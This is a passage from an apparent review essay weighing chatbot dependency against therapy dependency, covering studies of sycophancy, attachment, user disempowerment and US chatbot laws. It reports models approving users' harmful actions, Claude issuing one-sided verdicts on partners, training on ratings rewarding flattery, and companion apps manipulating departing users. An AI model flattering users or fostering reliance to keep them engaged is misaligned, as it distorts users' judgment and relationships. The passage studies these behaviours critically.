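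The strongest effects came at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it, perhaps because they found it unsettling for a chatbot to claim it had had a childhood. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had been getting warmer, with a typical 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. A company that made such a model somewhat friendlier would probably increase users' attachment to it.

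Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment. This is a little surprising, since a therapist's knowledge of a client's history is one reason it is hard to switch therapists. Four weeks of short chats may not have given the chatbot much useful history to draw on.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also gain influence over someone by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the study in Science that Loyola University Chicago summarised. The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages describing something the user had done or was considering.

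When users made ordinary requests for advice, the models approved of their actions 48 percent more often than people did. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 percent of these. They also approved of 47 percent of plainly harmful actions, such as forging a signature.

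The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than humans do, seems to be the average of these three numbers. If so, it is a gap in percentage points, and the models would have approved about 87 percent of the time on ordinary advice, where the human rate was 39 percent. The average is odd because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design. The gap for ordinary advice is more useful to someone who wants to know how a chatbot will respond to an account of their marriage.

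In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues tested how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants exchanged eight rounds of messages about a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

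| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
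| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approving replies made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also made people trust the adviser more and want to come back. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one.

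The effects on conviction and repair were weaker for real conflicts, as one would expect when people already have an opinion about what happened. Nobody had independently judged who was right in those conflicts. Some participants presumably were, and a chatbot that told them otherwise would have given them bad advice.

The experiments also had no neutral reply, because people tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. The results therefore compare an approving adviser with a disapproving one, and the criticism may account for part of the difference. A good therapist would probably neither approve nor disapprove at first, and might ask what the sister or husband would say.

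In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote every reply. Participants who thought they were reading a person's reply trusted the writer more and were more willing to return. Approval had the same effect on participants' judgment whether they believed it came from a person or an AI. A human therapist who always takes the client's side could therefore do the same damage and be better liked for it. This supports Alpert's complaint about therapists who only nod and reassure.

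Cheng and colleagues use "dependence" in their paper's title to mean something weaker than dependency on a therapist. They measured only trust and intention to return after a single exchange. A better test would give people either an approving or a challenging chatbot for several months, then compare how many in each group still consult friends before making a decision.

### Comparisons still to be made

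Several trials from 2026 have designs that could answer the question about dependency if researchers added measures of it. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. They measured depression, anxiety and well-being, but a tool could improve all three and still make people reluctant to stop using it.

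No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clients to a chatbot or a human therapist and then measured dependency on each. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, came closer than most. In an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, 263 adults received written feedback from either a human or an AI. The researchers told them who had written it, sometimes falsely. This can separate the effect of the words from the effect of believing that a person wrote them. The same method could show whether people become more attached when they believe the same words come from a human rather than a machine. However, psychologists reviewed the AI's feedback before patients saw it, and the course had a fixed length, so nobody could prolong treatment.

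Researchers testing commercial tools often count more use as a success. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) tested a tool from the company Limbic with the goal of increasing use. Researchers running such trials also need to check whether people can stop using the tool once they are well.

Flourish never resisted a goodbye in the farewell audit, but it does reward users for coming back. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial with 486 American undergraduates, the app used streaks and badges, although its designers also meant it to steer students towards other people. Researchers could compare it with a version without streaks and badges to see whether rewards for daily use make the app harder to give up.

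### Which premises the experiments test

None of these trials varied how therapists earn money, so they provide no evidence on whether therapists profit from longer treatment or prolong it for that reason.

Experiments on users can show what a company would gain from a particular design, though they cannot test the premise that AI support tools have no profit motive behind them. Cheng and colleagues found that approval makes people more willing to return, and Kirk and colleagues found that moderate warmth makes them want more AI companionship. A company that depends on return visits therefore has a reason to build both into its product. The Canadian trial suggests that the gain may be limited, since few students stayed with a chatbot that offered plenty of warmth and support.

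Of these trials, Kirk and colleagues' provides the strongest evidence against the premise that a helper that gains nothing from dependency does not foster it. Their chatbot had nothing to sell, yet users grew sadder over the weeks about conversations ending, even with the cold versions. The breakup trial is mildly encouraging for defenders, because one session did some good and required no second visit. Fang and colleagues' null result shows only that voice and topic made no detectable difference. The French trial concerns the effects of using AI more, regardless of who profits.

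Therabot would be the best tool for testing this premise, and its developers could test it with small changes to their trial. They could adapt the Dutch questionnaire on care dependency for a chatbot, give it to users every two weeks, and then switch the app off for a randomly chosen half.

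## Usage records, surveys and interviews on reliance on chatbots

Company records, surveys and interviews, unlike the trials, mostly cover people who started using chatbots on their own, some of whom have used them for years. This evidence is more useful for estimating how many people rely on chatbots and describing that reliance than for determining what caused it.

### How many people seek support from AI

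Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have asked it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, according to Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026). Almost half of users in severe psychological distress have done so. Other surveys give very different figures. The table includes several cited by Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* and by Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *From Reliance to Overreliance*.

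| People surveyed | What they used AI for | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Nearly a third | Gawel |
| Adults | As a personal therapist | More than a quarter | Suh and colleagues |
| US adolescents and young adults | Mental health advice | About a fifth | Suh and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% | Nguyen and colleagues |
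| US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| US adults | Companionship | 4% | Nguyen and colleagues |

Gawel's figure covers only people who use generative AI, so the share of all adults is probably lower. The questions also differ. Someone who once asked a chatbot how to sleep better before an exam might count as having sought mental health help, but would probably not say they use a chatbot as a therapist.

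*Can AI really care?*, an article from Santa Clara University, lists therapy and companionship as the most common reason Americans used ChatGPT in 2025. This is probably an exaggeration. Suh and colleagues describe a ranking of this kind as an analysis of uses that people reported publicly, and people may be more inclined to write about getting help with a divorce than with a spreadsheet. OpenAI engineers estimated that 5 to 10 percent of ChatGPT users relied on it for mental health support. Anthropic reported that fewer than 8 percent of a large sample of Claude conversations from December 2025 were about relationships and lifestyle.

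Many people seem to use chatbots in addition to human help. Suh and colleagues cite a survey in which more than a third of psychologists said they have patients who use AI as an additional source of mental health care. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support, and most had not replaced anyone with a chatbot. They used it at hours when their therapist was unavailable, or for worries that seemed too small to take to a friend. Several had lost access to therapy or given it up because of the cost, so the chatbot had not drawn them away from a therapist.

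### Attachment among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when this was published in October 2025, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people. The same share of its current 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million.

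OpenAI wrote a guide for distinguishing healthy use from worrying use, and outside clinicians reviewed it. One worrying sign is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. That is close to dependency, but OpenAI can judge it only from what people type. A user who has stopped seeing friends and never mentions it would probably not be counted.

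OpenAI also warns that its system flags some people by mistake, which matters a great deal when a problem is rare. OpenAI does not give its error rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are attached, and the system finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 of the other users, or about 700 people. OpenAI would then report 1,500 attached users, or 0.15 percent, when the true figure was 0.1 percent and nearly half the people flagged were not attached.

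The signs of attachment appeared in 0.03 percent of messages. If attached users write as many messages as other people, about one in five of their messages shows these signs, or fewer if they write more. A safety check that looks at one message at a time would therefore usually miss the attachment.

The 0.15 percent is a share of all users, including the many who use ChatGPT only for work or recipes. If all the attached users were among the 5 to 10 percent who rely on it for mental health support, they would make up 1.5 to 3 percent of that group. This is a rough calculation from two separate estimates, but it gives a better idea of the risk to someone who uses ChatGPT in place of a therapist.

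OpenAI had studied attachment once before, with the MIT researchers who ran the four-week trial. Alongside the trial, they analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users, who had the worst mental and social outcomes, also had more emotional conversations. Some used pet names or discussed whether the AI was conscious. As in the trial's main results, heavy use could have caused their troubles or resulted from them.

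### Deference to Claude

The argument about therapists concerns power as well as attachment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people were handing their judgment to Claude. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had one Claude model discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rate the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe".

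The researchers consider a person *disempowered* if talking to an AI makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. The researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation was the kind that could have one of these effects. They also recorded four conditions that might make such effects more likely.

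| What the model looked for | Example of a severe case | How often severe cases occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
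| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits completely to Claude's wisdom | 1 in 3,900 |

Averages across all conversations understate the risk in personal ones. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of the sample.

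In many of the personal conversations, users asked Claude to settle who was right in a quarrel. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and told some users to leave. Other people asked for the exact words to send to someone they were dating, apparently sent them, and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it and felt the messages had not sounded like them.

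Anthropic emphasises that Claude did not push people into this. Users asked for verdicts and scripts and rarely objected to what they got. This supports the suspicion that a model can gain influence over people even when neither it nor its maker seeks it. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and it holds users partly responsible. A good therapist whose client asks "am I wrong?" would often help the client think through the question, so Claude's readiness to give a verdict is a fault even when the user wants one.

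Users who were attached to Claude most often used it as a substitute therapist. Some of the most reliant users asked it whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. Some dismissed therapy or their families as unhelpful. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have no other support left, though most users had some.

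The ratings are imprecise. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. In some conversations rated as submission to Claude, users were making Claude call them "Master". The rates are also shares of conversations, not people, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15 percent of users. Someone who opens ten conversations a day could count ten times, or not at all if each one looks ordinary on its own.

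### How users rate these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs, often by expressing regret, of having already acted against their own values or judgment. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

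People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that questioned them. Still, the pattern suggests that a company training its chatbot directly on ratings could reward it for taking over users' decisions, much as OpenAI's use of ratings seems to have rewarded flattery.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own training favored disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a model into such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and let one of Anthropic's reward models choose the best. Giving the reward model more replies to choose from changed the share of disempowering choices little. The reward model was trained to favor honest and harmless replies, which may have offset users' taste for being told what to do, but this training did not teach it to avoid disempowering replies.

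Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic released two new models at about that time, but the overall increase was gradual, and the researchers could not identify a cause. One possible explanation is that people have fewer simple errors to complain about as models improve, so personal conversations may make up more of the ratings.

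### The same people a year later

One week of conversations can't show whether someone's reliance grows or fades. Suh and colleagues followed up 149 adults who had completed a five-week study in the summer of 2024. In that study, researchers had asked 89 of them to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for social and emotional purposes, such as managing stress or talking through personal struggles. The other 60 had carried on as usual.

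A year later, 114 of the participants answered questions about *problematic use*, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. The average score was low, at 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people (6.1 percent) scored above the midpoint. In a sample this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent. People who had spent five weeks confiding in a chatbot did not score significantly higher than the others, so the experience does not seem to have started a lasting habit in most of them.

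People who said in 2024 that they used AI for company or to escape their problems tended to score higher on problematic use a year later. Suh and colleagues found that problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). Even people who had started with practical aims scored higher if they now used AI for emotional support.

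Some of the correlation between emotional use and problematic use is built into the questionnaire, because the scale for problematic use counts turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a symptom. Someone who gets relief this way and could stop at any time would still score higher. The researchers also measured both kinds of use at the same time, so they can't tell which came first.

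The researchers left out two of the scale's original questions, about feeling anxious without the chatbot and about failed attempts to cut down, because another part of their survey covered similar topics. Those two questions come closest to measuring whether the chatbot is hard to give up. The people who did not return for the follow-up were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and 74 percent of them had a mental health condition, compared with 47 percent of those who stayed. The follow-up may therefore have missed some of the people most at risk.

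### What people write to companion apps

Signs of reliance at first seem far more common on companion apps. Nguyen and colleagues studied conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They excluded transcripts that were purely storytelling and had people read the remaining 114 for signs of *emotional overreliance*, defined as reliance that has become intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They found at least one related behaviour in 63.2 percent of these transcripts.

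Nguyen and colleagues counted much milder behaviour than the severe reliance found in 1 in 2,500 Claude conversations, so the two results are not comparable. The most common sign was treating the chatbot as a real companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. They also counted sharing details of one's private life. Both are ordinary ways to use an app that its maker sells as a friend.

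More worrying signs were less common. In 16 transcripts (14 percent), people looked to the chatbot itself for comfort or emotional support, and in 13 (11 percent) they let it judge emotional matters for them, such as whether they were overreacting to something a partner had done. In five, the person seemed to no longer need to talk to anyone else, and in one, the person compulsively returned to the app. As on the Australian helpline, a few people accounted for most of the behaviour, with five transcripts containing 61 percent of the messages that showed any sign of overreliance.

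The researchers separately looked for harm that they could link to the chatbot and found it in 10.5 percent of transcripts. Much of it was anger, sadness or distress, though one transcript involved a divorce. They also counted dependency on the chatbot as a harm, which partly explains the overlap they found between overreliance and harm.

Many of the transcripts covered too little time to show a habit. Of the 63 people whose files included usable dates, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. The people who shared their conversations may also have been unusual, since only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to do so, and those with the most embarrassing conversations had the most reason to refuse.

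The harm alleged in lawsuits is much more serious. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, grew deeply attached to a Character.AI character and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. These claims are unproven, and KFF Health News reported that Character.AI and Google are settling lawsuits of this kind.

### When people call themselves dependent

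A quarter of young adults who regularly use chatbots may think they are dependent on them, yet standard questionnaires would detect hardly any of this. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but on average these 74 disagreed with statements from existing scales of AI dependence. They typically disagreed with "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and strongly disagreed that they could not bear to lose access.

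Their written answers help explain this. Most of them used "dependence" to mean turning to a chatbot first for nearly everything, using it to save effort, and letting it do their thinking. One had relied on it completely to pass a maths class, and another felt their programming skills were fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. A few described something closer to emotional dependency, including one who felt unable to make a decision or calm down when anxious without first talking to a chatbot.

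Milton and colleagues conclude that scales based on addiction research miss much of what young people experience. People may also use the word "dependent" loosely, as they might say they depend on their phone for directions. The share of people counted as dependent can range from a quarter to almost none, based on how researchers ask. The sample adds to the uncertainty because the researchers recruited people through a newsletter for interns and a website that pays for survey answers.

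The people who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. Session length did not clearly distinguish the two groups, which fits the idea that return visits are a better warning sign than long conversations. The researchers also asked about 15 features of chatbot design. Only one, how the chatbot validated or supported the person's thoughts and feelings, was clearly linked to feeling dependent.

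Some researchers think talk of chatbot addiction is overstated. Milton and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux to support the worry that researchers may be treating ordinary chatbot use as an illness. Critics cited by Suh and colleagues say that heavy use should not count as a disorder without clear evidence that people have lost control, are distressed and are functioning worse in daily life. None of the studies of dependence described here provides that evidence. Suh and colleagues relied on a short questionnaire, Nguyen and colleagues had only transcripts, and most of the young adults who called themselves dependent denied having the symptoms.

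Some people say they have tried to stop and failed. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Language models classed 176 of the posts as mainly about addiction, dependency or AI displacing relationships, and another 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. One isolated poster described about a year of addiction to AI and thought it might end because the chatbot had finally written something that filled them with guilt and shame.

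People join a forum about chatbot addiction because they have the problem or fear it, so the posts can't show how common it is. The percentages in the paper also imply that the researchers counted only about 1,200 posts by theme, roughly half of those they collected. But the posts about relapse suggest that some people find chatbots hard to give up, a difficulty most of the surveys barely asked about.

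### Why people choose a chatbot

Among the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, some switched to a chatbot because therapy cost too much or they had lost their insurance, and several because they had moved and left both their therapist and their friends behind. They did not say that therapists had kept them in treatment for the money, as some presumably would have if many clients believed this. One man complained that therapists would label a problem, suggest two or three quick fixes and move on, which is nearly the opposite of prolonging treatment.

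Many also worried about burdening friends, who might tire of hearing about their problems, while a chatbot does not get tired. Others wanted to avoid judgment. One person felt judged when talking to a real person, even while knowing that the person was not judging them. This resembles Colby's remark that a computer will not look down on anyone, but these people wanted to avoid the opinions of other people in general, including their friends, and were not accusing therapists of abusing their power.

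For the Santa Clara University article, the psychologist Xiaochen Luo and the computer scientist Smita Ghosh analysed Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy. People liked that it was supportive, always available and seemingly objective. Many believed it was less likely than a professional to be biased, make mistakes or give inconsistent advice. Of these views, the belief in its objectivity is closest to the incentive argument, since an adviser with nothing to gain should be more impartial. But people do not seem to have meant bias caused by fees, and the tests of sycophancy give good reason to doubt that ChatGPT is impartial when someone describes their own quarrel.

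Both groups had already chosen to use chatbots, and people who distrust therapists' motives may not say so unless asked. A survey could ask former clients whether the fee ever made them doubt a therapist's advice to continue. From the evidence so far, the argument about therapists' incentives seems to matter more to commentators than to people who use chatbots for support.

Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed suspected the chatbot companies of having a financial motive. One said that companies want more engagement and that people chat for longer than they otherwise would. Another compared the questions at the end of every reply to social media tricks.

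### Staying with a chatbot they distrust

Some people who were suspicious of their chatbots kept using them. Several of those interviewed had written standing instructions telling their chatbot not to flatter them, and some regularly asked it to argue the other side. One person told a chatbot to stop asking questions, and it replied that it would not bother them any more. Another was moving away from character apps because they had read about chatbots that manipulate users who say goodbye.

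The people who kept using chatbots mostly knew the risks. A chatbot was cheap, answered at once and did not judge them, and nothing else available to them offered all three. One woman reasoned that if the company was going to use her data anyway, she might as well get something out of it. Vecchione and colleagues therefore argue that continued use is not a sign of trust, because people with few alternatives will put up with a tool they have doubts about.

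Some users thought the chatbot had made their problems worse. One woman said it encouraged her to dissect every conversation when she could have moved on much faster. Her account resembles Lipson's example of the anxious emailer. Another woman found that a chatbot's constant questions made her spiral, and talking to a human therapist later resolved the problem.

A person can also both lack alternatives and be dependent. The man who complained about quick fixes had given up therapy, partly because of the cost. He used a chatbot for hours at a time and built a romantic companion on ChatGPT that he knew was not real. When he cut back, he noticed what he called withdrawal and decided he was addicted. Then OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and he felt the company had "lobotomized" his companion. He tried to recreate her on another platform but got only a poor copy. A therapist can also retire or move away,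 but would normally warn a client and help them find someone else.

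## Why AI and human therapists are hard to compare

Losing a chatbot may be as distressing as having a therapist retire, but no researcher seems to have measured dependency on chatbots and on therapists with the same questionnaire. The published figures for the two come from different groups of people, who got different amounts of help and answered different questions.

### Different people, hours and products

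Many people who confide in a chatbot would otherwise have no therapist. Suppose a man who cannot afford $200 a session becomes attached to ChatGPT. Even if a study found that chatbots make people more dependent than therapists do, he could still be better off with the chatbot, because his alternative was no help.

The people who use chatbots for their mental health and the people who see human therapists also overlap. In a 2025 US survey of people with ongoing mental health conditions, 63.7 percent of those who used chatbots this way had also sought help from a human therapist that year, according to Therapy Meets Numbers' *How do we counter this*. If a woman sees a therapist every week, talks to Claude every night and starts to feel unable to make decisions alone, it is hard to say which of them she depends on.

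Questionnaires written about human therapists can mislead when researchers use them for chatbots, and vice versa. Patients filling in the Dutch Care Dependency Questionnaire are asked whether they will miss their therapist after treatment ends, but a chatbot subscription has no planned end. They are also asked whether only this therapist can help, and someone who can't afford therapy might truthfully say that of a chatbot. The scale of problematic AI use in Suh and colleagues' follow-up would be misleading for human therapy. It counts turning to a chatbot for relief from anxiety as a symptom, whereas a client who takes anxiety to a therapist is using therapy as intended. Herbener and Damholdt (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* that little is known about how therapy from chatbots and robots changes people. Researchers therefore can't yet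 say which kinds of reliance on a chatbot help someone recover.

The amount of help differs even more than the questions. A client who has a weekly 50-minute session for 48 weeks gets 40 hours of therapy a year, while a person who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes on 300 days gets 200 hours. Suppose 10 out of 100 such clients and 20 out of 100 such chatbot users become dependent. The chatbot is then twice as risky per person but less than half as risky per hour, with one case per 1,000 hours compared with 2.5 for therapy. The rate per person is more useful to someone choosing between them, because unlimited access is part of what a chatbot offers.

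A study of 5,000 users of one chatbot covers only one product, while a study of 50 therapists covers 50 ways of treating people. The chatbot results may not apply to another product, such as Replika, or even to the same chatbot a month later. Therapists change their habits too, but at different times, whereas a company can change a chatbot for all its users within days. In April 2025, an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached users within two days and was withdrawn within a week.

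### One week of ChatGPT and a course of therapy

Two published figures show how much these differences matter. Among Gerke and colleagues' former outpatients, 0.5 percent had felt addicted to their therapist. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Each reasonable adjustment to these figures changes how therapy and ChatGPT compare on dependence, although the unadjusted rate for therapy is more than three times as high.

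| Comparison | Therapy patients | ChatGPT users | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 0.5% | 0.15% | Therapy more than 3 times worse |
| Only ChatGPT users who rely on it for mental health support | 0.5% | 1.5–3% | ChatGPT 3 to 6 times worse |
| The same users over a year instead of a week | 0.5% | 6–12% | ChatGPT 12 to 24 times worse |
| The same, but with Gerke's hospital patients | 12.7% | 6–12% | Therapy up to about twice as bad |

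The second row assumes that every attached user is among the 5 to 10 percent who rely on ChatGPT for support. The third row adds an invented assumption that the attached users are a completely new group every three months. If the same people stayed attached all year, the yearly figure would be no higher than the weekly one, though their attachment would be more worrying because it lasted.

The last difference is that Gerke's patients answered a question about how they had felt, so they could report feelings they had never mentioned to their therapist, whereas OpenAI could count only what users typed. No calculation can correct for this.

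### A chatbot marked on a therapist's scale

Researchers have at least compared AI and human therapists on skill. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, scored a chatbot on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to rate human therapists. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence.

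Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate problems, such as perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations, each had one 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy with the chatbot. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts. For comparison, the researchers pooled 18 earlier studies that had used the scale to rate human practitioners.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the chatbot averaged 38.1 points after adjustment and the humans averaged 40.3. The chatbot reached the threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. The average human only just reached it, so the comparison is not very demanding. The chatbot was better at showing empathy and working collaboratively, and worse at identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting its methods to the person.

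The chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below human therapists overall. The gap was only 0.08 against the six best studies of human therapists, which could be due to chance, and the chatbot scored 0.52 higher than the therapists in five studies of medium quality. Its overall deficit must therefore come largely from the remaining studies, which were presumably the weakest, and this makes the deficit less convincing. The comparison is also indirect, because the human therapists had treated other clients, often with different problems, and other people had rated them.

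The scale measures how well a therapist conducts a session, not whether the client gets better or can manage alone afterwards. A second model tracked the time and steered the chatbot towards a polite ending, so the study could not show whether the chatbot would otherwise have kept a student talking. The scale may even give a sycophantic chatbot higher scores, because validation can look like warmth. Herbener told Dolan that researchers may need entirely new assessments that account for chatbots' tendency to affirm users too much.

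The raters also knew that they were rating a chatbot. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* that people rate therapy transcripts differently depending on whether they think a human or an AI is speaking. In a smaller pilot, *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5* (2025), 75 mental health professionals and trainees compared a human therapist with a chatbot, but they saw only one transcript of each.

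### What restrains a therapist

An incentive does less harm if someone can punish people for acting on it. The American Counseling Association's code requires counsellors to end treatment that no longer helps and forbids them to exploit clients. It also bans sexual or romantic relationships with current clients, and with former clients for five years after the last professional contact. The association can expel a member, but only a state licensing authority can stop a counsellor from practising.

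Some human helpers don't need a licence. Illinois, for example, exempts clergy who offer explicitly religious counselling and people who draw on their own experience of mental illness to support others. Clients of these helpers have no licensing board to complain to, though they can still go to the police or sue.

Licensing authorities depend heavily on complaints, which makes them slow. John Rosen, one of the therapists Jeffrey Masson wrote about, faced more than 100 accusations by the time he surrendered his licence. Still, the rule against sex with clients is clear, so an investigator who can establish what happened doesn't have to decide whether it was good treatment.

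The duty to end treatment is much harder to enforce. Whether a client needed a fortieth session is a matter of judgment, and the main witness may be a client who fears losing the therapist. The German complaints about therapy mostly concerned boundary violations and broken agreements, not needless treatment.

Therapists' behavior suggests that the duty is a weak restraint. Dutch therapists prolonged some treatments to reach a higher fee, even though they too were subject to professional rules, and the therapists in Alpert's figures seldom referred patients elsewhere when treatment was failing. An insurer that refuses to pay is probably a stronger check than an ethics code, but it may also cut off people who still need help.

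### What the law requires of chatbots

US legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most state chatbot rules on dependency protect only children.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling and notes but may not let it treat clients. Each violation can bring a $10,000 penalty.

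The Act exempts self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, and a general assistant that is never presented as a therapist can probably keep operating as before. A university could not offer the public a free tool like Therabot as therapy. The law may therefore block some of the tools whose makers have the least to gain from dependency, while people keep confiding in chatbots that carry ads.

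Utah allows mental health chatbots but limits how companies can make money from them. According to Moen's (2026) *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker, companies may not sell or share what users type, or use it to target ads. They must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, including whenever a user returns after seven days away. The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation. These rules remove some of the money companies can make from users' data, but companies can still charge clients a monthly subscription after they have recovered.

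A draft of California's first law on companion chatbots would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Slot machines also use unpredictable rewards. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), which gives the enacted text, contains neither rule. The law requires companies to remind users to take a break at least every three hours, but only users they know to be minors. It does not address frequent short visits, even by minors.

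In September 2026 California added Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must also assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*) and submit to independent audits. The assessments and audits address the danger that a product suddenly changes for every user.

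The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in June. That version would by default limit a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day in total. It would also bar a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needed to come back often, which would rule out many of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. Legislators amended the bill again before the governor signed it, so some details may have changed. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the signed package limits children's chatbot sessions.

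The June version also defined sycophancy as validating users with the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", so a prosecutor would not have to prove the company's intent. Records like Chai's, which track the replies that kept people talking, could be enough to prove the effect. But the bill banned only sycophancy strong enough to undermine a child's ability to make their own decisions, which would be much harder to prove.

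Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. In an announcement reposted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the governor presented this as a way to "interrupt extended use". The statute, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), does not mention breaks.

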